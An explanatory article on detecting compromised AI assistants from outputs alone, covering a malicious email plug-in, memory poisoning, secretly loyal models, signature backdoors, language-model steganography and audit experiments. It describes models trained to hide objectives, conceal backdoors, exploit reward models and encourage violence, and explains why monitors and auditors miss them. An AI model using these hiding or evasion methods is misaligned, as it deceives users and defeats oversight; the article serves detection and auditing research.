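# Can a compromised AI assistant be told apart from a working one by its outputs alone?

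## What it means to tell the two apart

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and, increasingly, to act for its user by reading files, sending email, searching the web and writing code. A compromised assistant does these things while partly serving a third party, without the knowledge of the user or the operator (the business that deploys it). It may slant its advice or pass on what the user typed, and still do the job well. Whether anyone could notice this from the outputs alone depends on what counts as an output. Here, outputs are the text, visible actions and timing that the user or an outside tester can observe. They do not include the model's internals, its training data or the server's records.

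A small case from September 2025 illustrates most of the problem. A developer had published postmark-mcp, a plug-in that lets an assistant send email through the mail service Postmark. (Such plug-ins are called MCP servers, after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to tools.) According to Koi, the security company that discovered the change, the first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's own address, including invoices, password resets and internal memos. When a user asked for an email, the tool still sent it and reported success to the assistant.

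Koi guessed that some 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day this way, assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use. The Hacker News (2025) put the upload at 15 September, with 1,643 downloads in all, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, so the copying had probably gone on for only days before Koi reported it. Koi's scanner had detected a change in the package's code, and the address was visible in the mail logs, but a user reading the chat window would have seen neither.

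### Where the fault can lie

The fault in that case was in a tool, not the language model. A tool is one of four places where a fault can occur.

An assistant can also be compromised through its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built secretly loyal models by further training open models to favour a principal only under a particular activation condition, the circumstance that switches the behaviour on.

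The fault can also lie in what the model reads before it answers: the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, or saved memories. Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real companies, meant to plant something in an assistant's memory. Most were hidden behind a "Summarize with AI" button. A user who clicked got the summary, and the assistant also got an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks such a button, forgets about it, and weeks later commits millions to a cloud vendor after the assistant warmly recommends it. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and their effect varied between assistants and over time.

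Finally, the compromise can lie in the machines and companies that carry the request. Many customers reach a model through a reseller, known as a relay or router, which decrypts each message before passing it on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a malicious router can rewrite the assistant's instructions to its tools or quietly copy secrets from the messages. An intruder on the server that runs the model could do at least as much.

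Different causes of bad behavior can look alike from outside. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, an instruction planted in something the assistant read, or a model update. The clients would see the same bad advice in each case.

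### Who is looking

How well anyone can judge such a case depends on which outputs they can see. A user sees the replies in one conversation or a handful, any actions displayed on the screen, and how long each reply took. Microsoft's finance chief received one vendor report and had no report from a clean assistant to compare it with.

In a black-box audit, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs, but can run tests a user would never try, such as asking the same question a thousand times, changing only the vendor's name, or putting the questions to another copy of the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the leading systems often stops at this level and depends on the developer's discretion. But an auditor who opens a fresh account tests a model with no memories and no plug-ins. That audit would pass both the finance chief's assistant and the one with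 postmark-mcp installed, however many queries the auditor sent, because each fault is in one customer's set-up.

The operator has records of prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outgoing mail. If the logs captured the relevant details, a blind copy to an unfamiliar domain is easy to find. But the operator usually lacks access to the model itself. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's example, the financial firm can replay the incident through the parts it controls, while only the model's provider can check for poisoned training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and reaches a less certain conclusion than either.

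Whether more queries can make up for missing access depends on the auditor's task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the access, queries and computing power each one got. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people, queries and computing power mattered more than access. When the task was to spot lies told by four open language models, initial access to the models' internal activity was crucial, and extra queries helped modestly. Lie detection is the closer match to detecting a compromised assistant, but it was an easier task because the auditors could learn from labelled examples of lies, and someone looking for an unknown principal has no such examples. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights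 and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only query access did not. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also describes black-box methods as unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when triggered.

### How an ordinary reply can carry something extra

Even when there is no trigger to find, a sender has a lot of room to hide a message in text because of how a language model writes. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly these favour the top candidate. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and higher values make other tokens more likely. The software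 uses a random number to pick each token. A starting value called the seed determines the random numbers, so the same model, prompt and seed should give the same reply. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that in practice small numerical differences between runs sometimes change the result.

Suppose a reply so far reads "Thanks for your", and the model gives "message" a probability of one half and "email" and "note" a quarter each. A normal sampler picks one at random according to these probabilities. Someone who controls the sampler could instead pick the word that encodes the next bits of a secret, with "message" standing for 0, "email" for 10 and "note" for 11. An accomplice who knows the code could then recover the bits from the text. If the sender encrypts the secret first, its bits look random, and each word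 appears exactly as often as it would under normal sampling. This choice carries an average of 1.5 bits, which is its entropy, a measure of how uncertain the choice is. Rinberg and colleagues note that hiding schemes for language models can hide nearly as many bits as the entropy of the whole reply. At one bit per token, a 300-token answer could hide a 256-bit encryption key.

Reading such a reply more closely doesn't help a tester, and in the ideal case neither does reading a million of them. Cryptographers have proved this limit in several forms. Knowing the seed would help, because a trusted machine could then check whether the random draw produced those words.

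Steganography means hiding a message inside other content so that nobody notices it is there. In the classic setting, which Simmons described in 1984, prisoners plan an escape in messages that a warden reads. Steganography is one kind of covert channel, a hidden route that someone uses on purpose to send data. The blind copy in postmark-mcp was a much cruder kind. A side channel leaks data by accident, as when the timing of a reply depends on its content. Exfiltration means moving data out, by any route, to someone who is not entitled to it.

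### A test between two distributions

A sound assistant also varies its wording, so one odd reply is weak evidence that an assistant is compromised. The tester instead collects a sample of replies to some set of prompts and decides which of two probability distributions it came from, P for a sound assistant's replies or Q for a compromised one's. The detection rate is the share of compromised assistants that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound ones that it flags. A test has to be judged on both rates, because one that flags every assistant has a perfect detection rate but also flags every sound assistant.

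How hard the decision is depends on how far apart P and Q lie, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible reply x. It comes to zero when the distributions match, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The number of samples a tester needs is then roughly

n ≈ ln(1/error) / D

where D is the divergence per sample and "error" is the share of compromised assistants the tester will accept missing. The rule comes from a classical result in statistics, Stein's lemma, by which the best possible test, at a fixed false-positive rate, misses at a rate that shrinks roughly as e^(−nD).

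In the vendor example, two suppliers are equally good. A sound assistant recommends each half the time, while a compromised one recommends its principal's product 60% of the time. The divergence is about 0.020 nats per answer. To miss only 1% of such assistants, the tester needs ln(100), or 4.6, divided by 0.020, which is about 226 answers. A fuller calculation that also holds false positives to 1% gives about 530, so the rule is good for little more than the order of magnitude. If the compromised assistant recommends its principal's product only 51% of the time, the slant is a tenth as large and the rule gives about 23,000 answers, roughly a hundred times as many.

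A narrow activation condition also increases the number of prompts a tester needs. Suppose a compromised assistant behaves like a sound one except on one prompt in 10,000, where it does something no sound assistant would do. The divergence is then about 0.0001 nats per prompt, and the tester needs about 46,000 prompts. This assumes the tester's prompts meet the condition that often, but if the condition is a password, they may never meet it. Published divergences are also easy to misread, because researchers may report them per token or per reply, and a reply can contain hundreds of tokens.

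All this assumes that the tester knows P. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is circular for a language model's written reasoning, because anyone assembling a sample of innocent text must already be able to tell which texts are innocent. The paper proposes comparing two equally capable readers, one who may know the code and one who does not. If the text helps the first reader more, something is hidden in it. This test requires observing the suspected recipient, which most auditors of a commercial assistant cannot do.

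When compromise is rare, even a good test can flag mostly sound assistants. Suppose 1 assistant in 1,000 is compromised, and a test has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 assistants, the test flags 95 of the 100 compromised ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so about 8.7% of the flagged assistants are compromised. In a suspect group where 1 in 20 is compromised, that figure rises to about 83%. A second test would also help, but only if it makes different mistakes, and running the first one again will tend to flag the same harmless oddities.

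### Differing, leaking and serving someone

Most tests of outputs flag a model when it differs from a reference, and even a correct flag does not by itself show that the model is compromised. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays with the official versions of the two models they were selling, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Nine relays gave detectably different answers for at least one model. When the researchers retested 35 pairings of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. Such differences could come from a cheaper model sold under the same name, a stored answer, an added instruction or a changed setting. The customer may have agreed to some of these, so Wu and colleagues are right not to accuse anyone of malice.

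A leak is a separate finding, and it need not alter the assistant's answers. A relay can store every conversation while replying correctly, so the evidence usually has to come from somewhere other than the answers. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets. If anyone uses a token, that proves somebody read the place where it was stored. The tokens exposed three breaches at AI providers. Such a leak shows that a thief got into the provider, but the assistant may have had no part in it.

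To show that an assistant serves someone, a tester has to name the principal and show that the assistant gives it favours that a comparable party would not get. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends matched controls, which in the vendor example would mean asking the same questions about rival firms. It also reserves the term "secret loyalty" for loyalty that somebody instilled on purpose, and outputs are poor evidence of purpose. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. A model deliberately trained to defer to Musk could have behaved the same way.

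## Proofs that some hidden behaviour cannot be found by querying

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of compromise cannot be found by sending more prompts. Their proofs cover a backdoor that changes a model's answer only when someone supplies a secret trigger, and a message hidden in ordinary text. By contrast, a tester who sends enough prompts will eventually notice a small slant or a rare trigger.

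### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company could keep a way to get any application approved, say by changing the last few digits of the amount requested, and sell it to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on data it has held back, but it would find this backdoor much harder to detect.

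The company can build such a backdoor from a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the secret signing key can compute a signature, which is a short string, for any message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether a signature is valid for a given message. Without the signing key, no efficient program can produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

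Call the honest model h. The company treats each application as having three parts: the bulk of the form w, a single bit y, and a stretch of bits σ long enough to hold a signature. The altered model h′ follows this rule:

h′(w, y, σ) = the answer named by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To get a loan approved, the company sets y to "approve", signs the form and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits of the application change.

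If an auditor queries both models and finds an input on which they disagree, that input must contain a valid signature, since the models agree everywhere else. The auditor does not have the signing key, so they must have forged the signature, which the scheme rules out for any efficient program. The auditor will therefore almost certainly never see a disagreement.

Sending more queries doesn't help the auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a simpler backdoor that replaces the signature with a secret n-bit checksum, and even then a given input triggers it with probability only 2^(−n). At n = 128, a search would take about 10^38 queries. The signature has the further advantage for the attacker that people who have seen working triggers, or have read the verification key out of the model, still can't make new triggers.

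Someone who finds a signed application in the bank's logs can resubmit it with one bit of the signature changed and may see the answer flip. The proof therefore covers only auditors who have never come across a trigger such as this signed application.

Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Training adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can combine three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing any one weight then affects at most one copy and doesn't change the vote, so training has no direction in which to adjust the weights.

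Someone who inspects the model's internals might still spot the signature check. The same paper has another construction that stays hidden even from someone who can fully inspect the weights and training data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down that distribution for a pre-trained model. Kalavasis and others extended the result to language models in 2024 using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two that compute the same thing look alike. The method remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a stronger form of hiding from people who can read the weights, also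 objects that the 2024 result requires even honest models to contain scrambled circuits, which models that companies train in the usual way don't have. None of these limitations help an auditor who sees only outputs, because the signature backdoor already defeats one.

### What a warden can learn from a letter

The proofs about hidden messages return to Simmons's prison, with the warden in the place of the auditor.

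In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined the security of a hiding scheme by KL divergence. Let C be the distribution of innocent text and S the distribution of text with a message hidden in it. The scheme is ε-secure if

D(C‖S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. This puts a ceiling on every possible detector. Whatever the warden does with a letter, the result is a yes or a no, and no amount of processing can push two distributions further apart. If α is the warden's false-positive rate and β the share of hidden messages the warden misses, then

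α ln( α / (1−β) ) + (1−α) ln( (1−α) / β ) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the divergence between the warden's verdicts on innocent letters and on loaded ones. If ε = 0.01 nats per letter, a warden who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can catch at most about 8.7% of the loaded letters, and one who accepts no false positives misses at least 99% of them. The divergences add up over independent letters, so a warden who reads enough of them can eventually tell whether they are loaded. Under perfect security the total stays at zero, and the warden flags loaded letters exactly as often as innocent ones.

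Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, assumed less about the sender's knowledge and more about the warden's limits. Their sender doesn't know the distribution of innocent text and can only draw samples from it. Their warden has limited computing time and plays a game. The warden first draws as many innocent samples as they like, then submits messages of their own choosing and gets texts back. Either all of these texts hide the messages or all of them are innocent texts of the same length, and the warden has to say which. The warden's advantage is

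| Pr(says "hidden" when the texts hide messages) − Pr(says "hidden" when they are innocent) |

and the scheme is secure if this is negligible for every efficient warden.

The sender and receiver share a key, which selects a pseudorandom function that labels each possible piece of text 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the labels look random. To send a 1, the sender draws a piece of innocent text and sends it if its label is 1. If not, the sender draws once more and sends the result whatever its label. The receiver computes the labels to recover the bits. Up to about three in eight bits are wrong, but an error-correcting code can repair them.

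The warden fails because telling the sender's letters from innocent ones would require breaking the pseudorandom function. If the labels really were coin tosses, whether the sender keeps the first draw would not depend on what the text says, and the letters would follow exactly the distribution of innocent ones. So a warden who can tell the difference can also tell the function's labels from coin tosses.

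Hopper and colleagues say the weakest point of their constructions is the source of innocent text. No single piece of text may be too predictable, and the sender must be able to go back to the same point and draw again independently, which a person writing letters can't do reliably. According to *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008), some assumption of this sort is unavoidable because steganography runs into computational limits without any assumptions about the source.

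### Perfect hiding with a language model

A language model is a much better source than a person because software can read the exact probability of every next word. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, used these probabilities to reach a divergence of zero in theory.

The method uses a coupling, a joint distribution of two random quantities that leaves the distribution of each one unchanged. One quantity is the encrypted secret, which looks like a run of fair coin tosses, and the other is the model's text. Suppose the model gives "good" a probability of 60% and "fine" 40%, and the sender wants to send one secret bit. If the bit is 0, the sender always writes "good". If it is 1, the sender writes "fine" 80% of the time and "good" 20% of the time. Overall, "good" appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, the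 same as in the model's ordinary output. A receiver who sees "fine" knows that the bit is 1. One who sees "good" can be 83% sure that it is 0, and later words can resolve the remaining uncertainty.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a hiding scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A hiding scheme is a rule that sets the probability of each text for each secret. It is perfectly secure if the texts, averaged over all the secrets, follow the innocent distribution, which is also the condition for the rule to be a coupling. One of the many possible couplings is to ignore the secret and pick words normally, which is perfectly secure but sends no information. The couplings that send the most information are those with the lowest joint entropy.

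The researchers tested an approximate version by hiding random 80-bit strings in text from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was many orders of magnitude higher. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the scheme makes some bit errors and is slow when the sender uses a model's whole vocabulary.

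### Which assumptions hold for a real assistant

The backdoor theorem concerns classifiers, but its argument does not depend on the kind of output. Someone who controls an assistant's software could put a signature check in front of a language model, and an auditor sending prompts would be no more able to find it than the bank. A trigger that a model has learned from examples may be easier to find, because nothing guarantees that it is as hard to guess as a valid signature, and similar inputs may also activate it.

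The restriction to queries is realistic for users and most outside auditors, but not for the developer, who can look for the check in the code, or for an operator whose logs contain a trigger.

The steganography results assume that the sender knows the exact distribution of innocent text. An intruder on the server that runs an assistant meets this condition, because the assistant's innocent text is the output of a model and the intruder can read its exact probabilities. In other settings, this looks like the least plausible of the results' assumptions, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call it "often unrealistic", since normal content shifts over time and models only approximate it. The auditor usually can't read the model's probabilities, and is therefore worse off than the warden in the theorem, who also knows the distribution. The proofs would not cover an auditor who knew the seed,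 because they assume that the warden does not know the sender's random choices.

An intruder who controls only the weights has a harder task. The weights set the probability of each next token but do not make the random draw, so a model trained to hide secrets in its text has to shift those probabilities. A tester who repeats the same prompt many times could in principle detect the shift.

The accomplice also needs the key and access to the text. Few outsiders can see a private chat, so hiding messages this way makes most sense in text that gets shared, such as emails, web pages and published code. The text must also arrive intact. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume a warden who reads the text but doesn't change it. A user who rewrites the assistant's draft in their own words will usually destroy the message, although Hopper and colleagues also give schemes that survive limited tampering.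 Setting the temperature near zero leaves the sender almost no choices in which to hide a message.

Timing could also reveal the sender. In the GPT-2 tests, the most efficient setting took about ten times as long to choose the words as the model took to compute their probabilities. A proof that considers only the words doesn't rule out detection from that delay. Hopper and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the time of each bit as part of the message.

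Neither result covers an assistant that slants its advice in ordinary conversation. A perfectly secure hiding scheme leaves the probability of every reply unchanged, so it can't raise a favoured supplier from 50% of recommendations to 60%. A signature backdoor can change the advice completely, but only on inputs that contain a signature. A finance chief's questions won't contain one, though a supplier's web page that the assistant reads might. If an assistant favours its principal whenever anyone asks about suppliers, an auditor can ask about suppliers too, and can use statistics to work out how many questions are needed to detect the bias.

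### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Since detection can be impossible, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the bank might instead neutralise any backdoor. One of their methods adds random noise to several copies of each input and averages the model's answers. This works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works.

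Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a more thorough method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has detected and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around as on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each attempt uses the program three times and so fails at most 45% of the time. The majority answer over many attempts is therefore almost certainly right, even if the user never finds out which inputs are bad.

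The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for a suspicious input, the user queries the model at two random points on a straight line through that input and extrapolates. The user repeats this several times and takes the median. Each random point, taken alone, is an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will usually be accurate there, whatever the attacker has done to the suspicious one. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, whereas the number of examples needed to train a replacement grows at least in proportion to it. However, small errors also grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision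 trees.

All of these methods rely on a known rule that connects the right answer for one input to the right answers for others. Where the true answers have no structure, the paper shows that querying the suspect model helps little more than collecting the same number of correct examples, so the user might as well train a new model. Nobody has such a rule for questions like which supplier a company should choose. For an assistant, the nearest practical equivalent may be to have a trusted program reword documents before the assistant reads them. That would break an ordinary signature hidden in the text but would not affect a bias that needs no trigger.

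### Watching the reader instead of the text

Perfect security means that the warden can learn nothing from the letters. It doesn't stop the warden from noticing that a prisoner who has read one now knows when the guards change shift. Anwar and colleagues rely on this difference when they compare two readers, the suspected receiver and a trusted "sentinel" without the code. For each reader, they measure how much a text Z improves the best score that the reader can reach on some chosen task:

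I(reader) = score with Z − score without Z

The steganographic gap is then

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the share of the text's usefulness that the sentinel can't get at.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to keep track of a series of coin flips while writing their reasoning in code words. One model used "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. Reading this reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of a second model, which had learned only "Sun" and "Moon", by 37 points. The 15-point gap is 29% of the first model's gain. When the second model had learned no code words, the gap was 92% of the first model's gain.

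The gap depends on what readers do, so it could in principle reveal even a perfectly hidden message. The experiments tested only code words and simple ciphers, and the sender and receiver were the same model reading its own reasoning.

The result also depends on the choice of sentinel and task. With a smaller model as sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model gained more from any help. In another test, a cipher scrambled the letters but left the numbers unchanged. The gap was close to zero when the task was to answer the original questions and large when the task was to spot remarks about being tested. An auditor therefore has to guess what a hidden message is for before looking for it.

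The gap also fails to detect bias that any reader could see. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in a gloomy tone for English applicants and a cheerful one for Welsh applicants, without mentioning nationality. The sentinel predicted the loan decisions from these summaries as accurately as the model did, so there was no positive gap. A supplier report that used a warm tone for the principal would go undetected for the same reason.

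Finally, the auditor must be able to replay the text to both readers, observe their responses safely, and see the effect before the test ends. If a thief read a hidden password today but didn't use it until next year, the auditor would measure no difference between the two readers.

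## An audit of models trained to favour one politician in secret

An auditor can't find a signature backdoor by querying the model, because nobody produces a valid signature by chance. Other hidden behaviours have triggers that an ordinary user could meet by accident, so an auditor might meet them too. Lamerton and Roger measured how well auditors detect one such behaviour in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026).

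### Building the loyalty

The researchers used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each one to favour a particular politician when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help that politician. In those cases, the model encourages the user, even towards violence, instead of refusing as it usually would. Otherwise, it behaves like a normal assistant.

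The training set held 60,237 artificial conversations. Some showed the loyalty. The rest were near misses, in which the user was, for example, a frustrated supporter with no extreme plans or an extremist who backed somebody else, and the model refused. The near misses narrowed the range of conversations in which the model acted on its loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger trained one 7-billion-parameter model without them, it also misbehaved in 19% of conversations about other politicians and in 39% of conversations where the user wanted to act against the favoured one.

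With the near misses included, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met its condition, at all three model sizes. It stayed off in 97.5% to 98.5% of conversations where the condition was missing, and in 99% to 100% of those about a different politician. An auditor who gets one element wrong therefore usually sees an ordinary refusal, with no hint of being close. During training, the researchers also penalised the models for drifting from the original model on everyday conversations, and the KL divergence on those conversations stayed below 0.006 nats per token.

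A second language model judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty. Its verdicts matched the researchers' in 45 of 50 cases, and all five errors were false positives, so the true activation rate may be a little lower than 70%.

### What the auditors knew and what they found

Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge. The last column gives the best result any fixed technique achieved on any of the main models.

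| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | 33% |

The audit used five fixed, or "static", techniques. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served. Another supplied the start of the model's reply for it to continue, and a third did the same with some supposedly private notes. The fourth dropped the chat format and had the model complete a sentence about the assistant's loyalty. In the last, the model wrote the user's side of the conversation as well as its own, so it answered its own questions. The audit collected 30 replies for each combination of model, technique and level, three to each of ten prompts.

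The 17% at level 4 was five replies out of 30, when the auditor simply asked the 7-billion-parameter model. Many other combinations of model and technique at that level scored zero, and each model averaged between 3% and 6% over the five techniques. A reply counted as a hit only if it involved the right politician, the right condition and encouragement of extreme action. This rule was sensible because models under pressure often produce false claims of hidden loyalties. The researchers read the 106 replies that their judge model had flagged and rejected 35.

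The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from the AI company Anthropic, which plays invented characters in long conversations with the model under test. Petri ran 20 audits of each model at each level. When the researchers read the transcripts from the first three levels, they never saw the loyalty. At level 5, they saw it in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one.

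Those figures are less of a success than they look, because untrained models can also give loyal-looking replies. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which nobody had made loyal to anyone, did so in 70% of its audits. In an earlier write-up of the experiment, the researchers explain that the loyalty consists of helping with something the user asks for, which weaker models often do without the training. The static techniques produced no confirmed false alarms on untrained models at any level.

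Swapping in other politicians' names is the way to tell loyalty from general recklessness. With the static techniques at level 5, the 7-billion-parameter model gave nine hits in 50 for its own politician and two to four in 50 for each of four others. The difference is in the expected direction, but the gap between nine and four could easily be chance. The difference was much clearer in the conversations written to test the loyalty, which an auditor wouldn't have. The loyalty appeared in 69.5% of those about the model's own politician and in none of the 100 about others.

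### How much the zeros prove

No hits in 30 replies is weaker evidence than it sounds. A technique that works 9.5% of the time would still produce no hits in 30 independent tries about 5% of the time. The replies also weren't fully independent, since they came from ten prompts. If the three replies to each prompt always gave the same result, the test would amount to ten tries and could miss a technique that works a quarter of the time.

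The zeros are more convincing taken together. Counting three further models described below, the researchers collected 3,150 replies at the first three levels with no hits. These prompts almost never work on these models, though a more inventive auditor might do better.

An auditor with no idea what to look for could instead send ordinary queries and wait. Suppose the condition occurs in 1 of every 100,000 queries, which is only a guess, and the model acts on it 70% of the time. For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the auditor needs

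n ≈ ln(20) / (0.7 × 0.00001) ≈ 430,000 queries

Running 430,000 queries at a cent each would cost $4,300, so money isn't the main obstacle. The auditor would also have to spot about three loyal replies among them, and a reviewer who wrongly flags one sound reply in 1,000 would raise 430 false alarms. The queries must also resemble real use, including long conversations in which someone's anger builds up, because repeating a set of standard exam questions would never meet the condition.

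The loyalty is much easier to detect when the auditor knows the condition that activates it and the principal it favours. At a 70% activation rate, three well-made conversations then give a 97% chance of seeing it.

Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which the loyal conversations made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. The loyalty still appeared in 56% to 65% of the test conversations that met its condition. Yet when Petri audited these models at level 5, with the condition and the politician stated in its instructions, it detected the loyalty in three of 20 audits of one model and in none of the audits of the other two. An auditor can have the right description of a condition and still fail to write a conversation that meets it.

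### Seeing that a model has changed

An auditor who has the original model can look for any change at all, without guessing the conditions under which it appears. On everyday conversations, the two larger models showed a divergence of about 0.004 nats per token. At that divergence, by the rule of thumb for sample sizes, an auditor needs 4.6 / 0.004, or about 1,150 tokens, to miss only 1% of altered models. Limiting false positives to 1% as well raises this to roughly 2,700 tokens, or nine replies of 300 tokens each.

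This is the best case because it assumes the auditor can read both models' token probabilities. An auditor who had the original's probabilities but only text from the suspect would need more tokens. Even so, a change that is invisible in conversation could be statistically detectable after a few thousand tokens of small talk unrelated to politics.

The auditor learns only that somebody changed the model, not which politician it favours. A customer of a commercial assistant also usually has no original model to compare it with.

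In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tried to identify how a model had been changed, as well as detect that it had. They trained models to insert a chosen word, sentence or type of thing into their answers on one kind of task, such as writing verse. Their method compares the altered and original models' token probabilities on 141 tasks and picks the three tasks where they differ most. It then samples both models' answers on those tasks and searches for words that recur in the altered model's answers but never appear in the original's.

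In the main test, on 108 altered models, the tampered task showed the largest shift in only 12, because harmless training had moved other tasks further. It ranked among the top three in 73. The full method identified the right task in 56 models, including 45 of the 53 that inserted the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30.

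This works well against a planted phrase that appears most of the time. It would probably miss the models trained to favour the politician, which have no fixed phrase and behave normally on any ordinary set of prompts.

### Reading the training data

The method that did find something in Lamerton and Roger's experiment was to examine the training data rather than the finished models. They gave a small, cheap language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how concerning each was, from 1 to 5. In the set where 12.5% of conversations were loyal, seven got the top score, and five of those were loyal. At 6.25%, three of the five top-scoring conversations were loyal, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

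Precision fell because each batch contained two harmless conversations that also got a 5, while the number of loyal ones kept shrinking. The monitor also missed many loyal conversations. A batch of 100 at 12.5% should contain about 12, and the monitor gave five of them the top score. But an investigator needs only one, because a training example that coaches a would-be attacker on behalf of a named politician has no innocent explanation. In the most diluted set, a person would have had to read only three conversations to find one.

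How far this carries over depends on how rare and how obvious the bad examples are. If 3.125% of the documents are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one bad example about 96% of the time. If one in 10,000 is bad, that falls to 1%, and the monitor would have to read about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also cites experiments in which innocent-looking data passed on a trait. A monitor that judges each example by its content would miss such data.

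The monitor also depends on whoever runs it, and an insider could keep the bad files away from it or tamper with it. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists insiders among the likely attackers because they have direct access to training data and systems. Users and outside auditors with only query access can't do this check at all.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Training data also determined the outcome of the best-known contest between auditors with different access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and told them nothing about the objective.

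The objective was to score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it not to reveal why it did this.

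| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, interpretability tools | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, training data, interpretability tools | 31 | Yes |
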